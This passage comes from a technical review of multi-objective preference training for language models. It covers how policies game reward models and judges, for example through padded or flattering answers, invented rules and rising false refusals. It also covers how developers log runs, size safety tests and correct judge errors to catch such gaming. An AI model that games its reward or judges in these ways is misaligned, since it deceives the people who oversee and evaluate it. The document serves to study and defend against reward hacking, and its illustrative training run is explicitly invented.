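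Liu and Yan favour methods that limit drift while still learning the recorded preferences, but on GSM8K 71% of the preferred answers were wrong. A policy that always favoured the right answer would therefore give the preferred responses only about 29% of the probability within each pair. PD-DPO, the primal-dual method described earlier, gave them 28.9%. That looks poor by Liu and Yan's standard, but PD-DPO reduced the chance of a wrong answer from 36.3% to about 0.3%. If correctness is a requirement, it did far better than Liu and Yan's own method, CoDPO, which increased that chance by 8.2 points.

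This study covers two objectives, but only one criterion at a time. CODPO avoids the problem for any criterion that has an accurate judge, since it always ranks a passing response above a failing one. Drift remains possible on a criterion without a judge. If the reward model tends to score longer responses higher, CODPO can create new conflict pairs for length at every update. Liu and Yan leave pairs generated during training to future work.

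### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that stays close to its reference during offline training is more prone to hacking when online training begins. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model offline with DPO, using $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version online on maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

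The measure of hacking divides the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and adds up the positive gaps over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. The most cautious policy had the highest total, so it appeared to hack the most.

There are two reasons to doubt this result. The value of $\beta$ also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so the runs differed in more than their offline training. The runs also used only three values of $\beta$, and three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six.

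The measure is also fragile. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about −3 million. This would happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero and a later one was about 36%, because the formula would then divide by roughly 0.0000001. Negative gaps count as no hacking in the total, so that run's low total may be an artefact.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, but the three policies had almost identical entropy, a measure of how spread out their choices are. The paper's proof also contradicts its proposition, because it shows entropy rising with $\beta$ rather than falling.

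The result is therefore weak evidence against a cautious warm-up. We can also infer little from it about training on several objectives or about CODPO, because the online stage used a policy gradient with one averaged reward and no judges. Xu and colleagues found that a long DPO warm-up can limit later progress, but their heavily trained model had made many more updates, whereas a high $\beta$ restrains how far each pair moves the policy.

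### What judges prevent

CODPO never treats a response as preferred if it fails a judge, even if the reward model scores it highly. This protects only against faults that developers anticipated.

In the earlier example about little-known lethal dangers, the reward model scored the careful answer −0.44 and a plain list of dangers 0.37, although Xu and colleagues considered the careful answer better. If the safety judge passed both, CODPO would rank the plain list higher.

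With judges, a policy can no longer get a failing response preferred by raising its reward score, so it gains more from responses that the judges wrongly pass. Once a response passes, only its reward score matters, and that score may be less informative than before. Suppose quality and reward-model error both have a variance of 1 across all samples, so that half of a typical increase in reward reflects better quality. The judges remove the worst responses, and the variance in quality among the rest falls to 0.25. If the errors vary as much as before, only 20% of a typical increase in reward now reflects better quality.

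Random errors like these mostly waste training, but errors that follow a pattern, such as a preference for length, do more damage because the policy can learn the pattern.

### Passing every judge while getting worse

Suppose a policy gives clear, padded or wrong answers to factual questions. A factuality judge fails wrong answers, and a second judge fails refusals, but no judge checks for padding. The reward model scores clear answers 3.0, padded ones 3.6 and wrong ones 2.5. Their true quality out of 10 is 9, 5 and 1, respectively. The table shows three points in an invented training run.

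| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answers | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Padded answers | 20% | 35% | 88% |
| Wrong answers | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Pass rate | 70% | 95% | 98% |
| Average reward | 2.97 | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Average true quality | 5.8 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

The pass rate and the reward rise throughout, but the policy ends up worse than it started.

CODPO's pairing rule pushes the policy toward padded answers. With four samples per prompt, about 75% of the groups at the start produce a pair that rejects a wrong answer, and 18% produce one that prefers a padded answer to a clear one. By the middle of the run, the judges have few wrong answers left to reject, so only about 19% of groups produce the first kind of pair, while 67% produce the second. Most of the remaining training therefore reinforces the reward model's mistaken preference for padding.

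If the developer noticed the padding, adding a judge for it would help, but the policy might then exaggerate another feature that the reward model scores highly, such as confident wording or flattery.

### How much of this comes from CODPO itself?

The only direct evidence is a single CODPO run by Xu and colleagues. They tested the policy on several benchmarks every 10 updates but don't report its reward scores or pass rates, so there is no over-optimisation curve for CODPO. It also isn't clear whether false refusals rose because the safety reward model favoured them. CRPG reduced refusals with the same judges and reward models, so those scorers can't fully explain the rise.

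Most of the other conclusions about CODPO come from different algorithms:

| Claim about CODPO | Basis |
|---|---|
| It never prefers a response that fails a judge | Its pairing rule |
| It can avoid PPO's collapse in coding | The CODPO run, which had no version without judges for comparison |
| Fresh samples can correct drift that stored pairs miss | Online and offline IPO, without judges |
| True quality can fall while reward rises | PPO and best-of-$n$ with one reward |
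| The policy can learn to exploit its judges | Policies trained with GRPO |
| Reward errors matter more once most responses pass | The pairing rule and the calculations above |

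## Monitoring a run and testing the result

In the invented run with padded answers, the pass rate and the average reward both rose while the answers got worse. A developer who logged only those two numbers would have kept training. Logging the KL divergence as well wouldn't have helped much, because reward and KL can both look fine while quality falls. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), many teams run a separate evaluation only at the final checkpoint, or not at all.

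### What to log

A CODPO run already produces many useful numbers, because the judges and the reward model score every response. A developer should log them separately for each task:

- The pass rate of each judge. A sudden jump may mean that the policy has found a kind of response that the judge wrongly passes. If the judges run in sequence to save computation, the later ones receive only responses that passed the earlier ones, so every judge should also check a small random sample.
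- The share of prompts that CODPO skips because no response passes. With four samples per prompt and a 50% pass rate, a share far above the expected 6% would mean that some prompts fail almost every time.
- The share of prompts on which every response passes, leaving the choice of pair to the reward model.
- The average reward, next to a held-out score that plays no part in training. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.
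- Response length, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.
- The KL divergence. A jump suggests unstable training, but a low value proves little. If the reference policy opens 10% of its replies with flattery and the trained policy opens all of them that way, with no other change, the divergence is only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.
- Benchmark scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. PPO's collapse in the CGPO experiment showed up only without them.

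Wang and colleagues warn that tracking individual features such as length detects only known faults. The log should therefore include some randomly chosen responses for people to read. If a fault appears in 5% of responses, reading 59 randomly chosen responses gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out score falls | Policy exploits the reward model | Blind human comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Return to that checkpoint and repair the reward model |
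| One judge's pass rate jumps | Judge wrongly passes a new kind of response | Read the responses that newly pass | Fix the judge, then resume from before the jump |
| CODPO skips more prompts | Contradictory requirements, an overly strict judge or a collapsed policy | Draw 16 or more samples and list which judges fail them | Remove impossible prompts, fix the judge or go back |
| Every response passes on most prompts | Task has become too easy for its judges | Have people check the reward model's choices | Add harder prompts or lower the task's weight |
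| Length rises, held-out score doesn't | Reward model favours long answers | Compare answers of similar length | Add a length judge or repair the reward model |
| Violations fall, false refusals rise | Safety training affects harmless prompts | Test harmful and similar harmless prompts | Lower the safety weight or extend the refusal judge |
| Zero-shot score falls, few-shot score holds | Policy has changed its answer format | Extract the answers by hand and rescore them | Add a format check or unit tests |
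| KL jumps, reward doesn't | Unstable updates | Repeat from the last checkpoint with a lower learning rate | Keep the lower rate or raise $\beta$ |

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a developer measures violations on 300 prompts every 10 updates, which is 60 checks in a run of 600 updates. If the true rate stays at 3%, about two of those checks will show 5% or more by chance. Others will look unusually good, so if the developer chooses the checkpoint with the best score, that score will overstate its quality. The final test should use prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

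### Scores from outside the training loop

Researchers often compare multi-objective methods by plotting Pareto fronts scored with the reward models used in training. This is weak evidence, because a method can get a better front by exploiting those models more. Suppose method A has a true quality of 6 on both objectives and method B has 5.5. If exploitation adds 0.5 to each of A's scores and 1.5 to each of B's, the plot shows A at 6.5 and B at 7, so B appears to dominate A even though it is worse on both objectives.

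A separate rater helps because it is likely to have different weaknesses from the reward models. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini as a second rater for MO-ODPO. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. This prevents a bias towards whichever response comes first from affecting the result, but it doesn't remove errors that the rater shares with the reward models, such as a preference for long answers.

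Running a strong rater throughout training can be expensive. For their warm-up experiment, Xu and colleagues built a cheaper substitute. They had a strong language model rank Llama 3 responses to real users' prompts, trained a new reward model on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, and used its average score to track helpfulness. They argue that the score is valid because training didn't depend on those prompts. However, they name LMSys-1M as a source of the prompts, and the engagement task also used prompts from it, so the two sets may overlap.

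Human readers are slower, but they can notice faults that nobody anticipated, as they did when Meta's policies learned to invent rules. They should compare outputs from the trained policy and its starting model without knowing which model wrote which.

### Violations and false refusals together

Either safety violations or false refusals are easy to reduce alone, because a policy can avoid all violations by refusing every request, or all false refusals by answering every request. Xu and colleagues wrote two matching sets of prompts, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the lights".

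With CODPO, violations fell from 3% to 1%, but false refusals rose from 16% to 24%. The effect on users depends on how often each kind of request occurs. If 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones that sound dangerous, these rates imply two fewer violations and 40 more false refusals. That may be worthwhile if the violations are instructions for a weapon, but probably not if they are rude jokes.

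Showing that a policy improved on both measures requires a large enough test set for each. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a claim that OpenAI's o1 model did better than other leading models on both. From a published chart, it estimates that o1 responded correctly to 274 of 313 harmful requests and 232 of 250 harmless ones, against 247 and 222 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By a standard test, the difference is clear on the harmful requests, but on the harmless ones two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. The original claim holds up only because it also relies on larger internal test sets.

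Length should also be paired with quality at a fixed length, and the pass rate with human ratings of the responses that pass.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

To compare two models with violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

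The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally safe. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, to 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, the numerator is about 0.23 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each model needs about 2,300 prompts.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
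| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 16% and 24% | 390 |

With only 200 test prompts, a model with a 1% violation rate would produce two violations on average, and a model with a 2% rate would produce four. The safer model would have at least as many violations as the other about 27% of the time. Xu and colleagues don't report the size of their safety test sets, so it is hard to tell how reliable the fall from 3% to 1% is.

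Comparing one model with a fixed limit takes fewer prompts than comparing two models, because only one rate is uncertain. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a formula for this comparison, which gives about 185 cases to distinguish a rate of 10% from a known 5%. The same formula gives about 980 to distinguish 2% from a fixed 1%. Giving two models the same prompts can also reduce the number needed, if they tend to fail on the same ones and the analysis compares them prompt by prompt.

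Taking several samples per prompt helps to identify which prompts are dangerous, but for the same number of responses, using more prompts usually gives a better estimate of the average rate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict over 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and three responses raised this to 95%.

### When a test finds no failures

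If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no failures in n prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The bound is 1% for 300 prompts and 0.15% for 2,000. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If the 2,000 prompts are split equally among ten kinds of harm, each kind has 200 prompts and a bound of 1.5%.

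These bounds hold only if the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $5/n$. The bounds also apply only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker may write very different ones.

Measuring very rare failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a shortcut for models fine-tuned to avoid a particular failure. The method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's token scores until failures are common enough to count, then uses those failures to estimate the original rate. It depends on choosing a suitable point to measure, because simply extending a trend line from common failures to rare ones can give a badly wrong estimate.

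### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge that counts violations also makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the judge detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. A model with a true rate of 1% then has a measured rate of about 2.9%, and one with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of about 3.8%. Distinguishing the two models takes about 6,500 prompts per model, compared with 2,300 if the judge made no mistakes.

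Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate both error rates and then correct the result. For violations, their formula becomes

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}$$

where $s$ is the share of violations that the judge detects and $f$ is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In the example, $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02) = 0.01$. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the error rates, which can be large. With 400 labelled safe responses, a 2% false-flag rate is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way, more than the 1% being measured. It may be easier to have people check every flagged response. With 2,300 prompts, that would be about 66 responses, although it wouldn't find the violations that the judge missed.

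The judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same correction for every model can produce false comparisons. This is a particular risk after training against a similar judge. Suppose the judge detects 90% of the starting model's violations but only 50% of the trained policy's, and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses from both. If the true violation rates are 2% and 3%, the measured rates are 3.8% and 3.4%, so the trained policy looks safer. Correcting its rate with the starting model's error rates gives 1.6%, about half the true figure. People therefore need to label responses from the trained policy as well.

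### When a new hack appears

The first step is to pause the run and save examples of the fault. The developer can then search earlier checkpoints to find when it began to spread.

A new judge is a good remedy for a fault with a clear test, such as an invented rule or a hard-coded answer. But if 95% of responses already have the fault, then with four samples per prompt, CODPO would skip about 81% of prompts. The developer should therefore return to a checkpoint where the fault was rare, and then add the judge. Going back without changing the judges or the reward model would probably only delay the problem.

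Padding and flattery are matters of degree, so repairing the reward model is often better. People can compare faulty and sound responses from the current policy, and the developer can retrain the reward model on their choices. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general repair called InfoRM, which passes each response through a compressed representation that keeps information useful for predicting preferences and discards the rest. This can remove accidental patterns, but if people in the training data preferred longer answers, the representation will probably keep information about length because it helps predict their preferences.

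InfoRM also provides a warning signal for reward hacking. Miao and colleagues measure how far each new response's representation lies from those of the starting model's responses, and flag the response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time for the starting model. The share of flagged responses should start near 1%, and a large rise is a reason to consider stopping. However, the signal only measures how unusual a response is, so it might also flag a much better response. The researchers used GPT-4 to decide which responses were hacked, so they may have missed hacks that fool GPT-4.

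*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of reward hacking in the policy's activations as it generates a response. These signs often appear early, before a judge could assess the finished text.

### Constraining a learned hacking signal

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, turn a learned signal into a constraint. Their method repairs a model after training, in three stages:

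1. Train a scorer to pick out the trained model's response from a group that also contains four responses from the starting model. The scorer learns what training has encouraged.
2. Split each score into contributions from many small features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the scorer's internal activity with a few active features at a time.
3. Compare the contributions on known hacked responses with their usual values. Features that raise the score and are more than two standard deviations above normal count as hacking features.

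In a test on overlong answers, this found 22 hacking features, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats. The score then divides into a clean part, $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$, and a hacking part, $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$. The constrained version trains the model further on

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{clean}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{hack}}] \le \epsilon$$

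with $\epsilon$ typically at 10–20% of the hacking part's original average. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

The table compares this with other methods. The gap is the proxy reward minus the score from a gold reward model, so a smaller gap suggests less reward hacking. The refusal figures come from a separate test of excessive caution.

| Method | Gold score | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
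|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with KL regularisation | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, fixed penalty on hacking | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| IR³, constrained | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| IR³, fine-tuning on filtered responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The constrained version cut the gap by about three quarters. It refused far fewer harmless requests than PPO and at least as many harmful ones. It did no better than a fixed penalty, so its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to choose the penalty's size. The fine-tuning version, which resembles CRRAFT, samples 16 responses, discards those with a high hacking score and trains on the best of the rest. It uses much less computation.

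The formula for the constrained version includes the scorer's constant term in the hacking part, although this constant has nothing to do with hacking. This flaw could matter in practice. Suppose the hacking features contribute 1.0 on average and the constant is 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A limit of 20% of that total would be 0.3, but the total can't fall below 0.5 because hacking features never contribute less than zero. The multiplier would then keep rising. Leaving out the constant fixes this.

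IR³ also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so someone has to notice the problem first. Beigi and colleagues did not test IR³ with CODPO. A developer could use the hacking score as another judge that fails any response scoring above a threshold, but the policy might then learn hacks that the score doesn't detect. The developer would still need the held-out score and the human reading.
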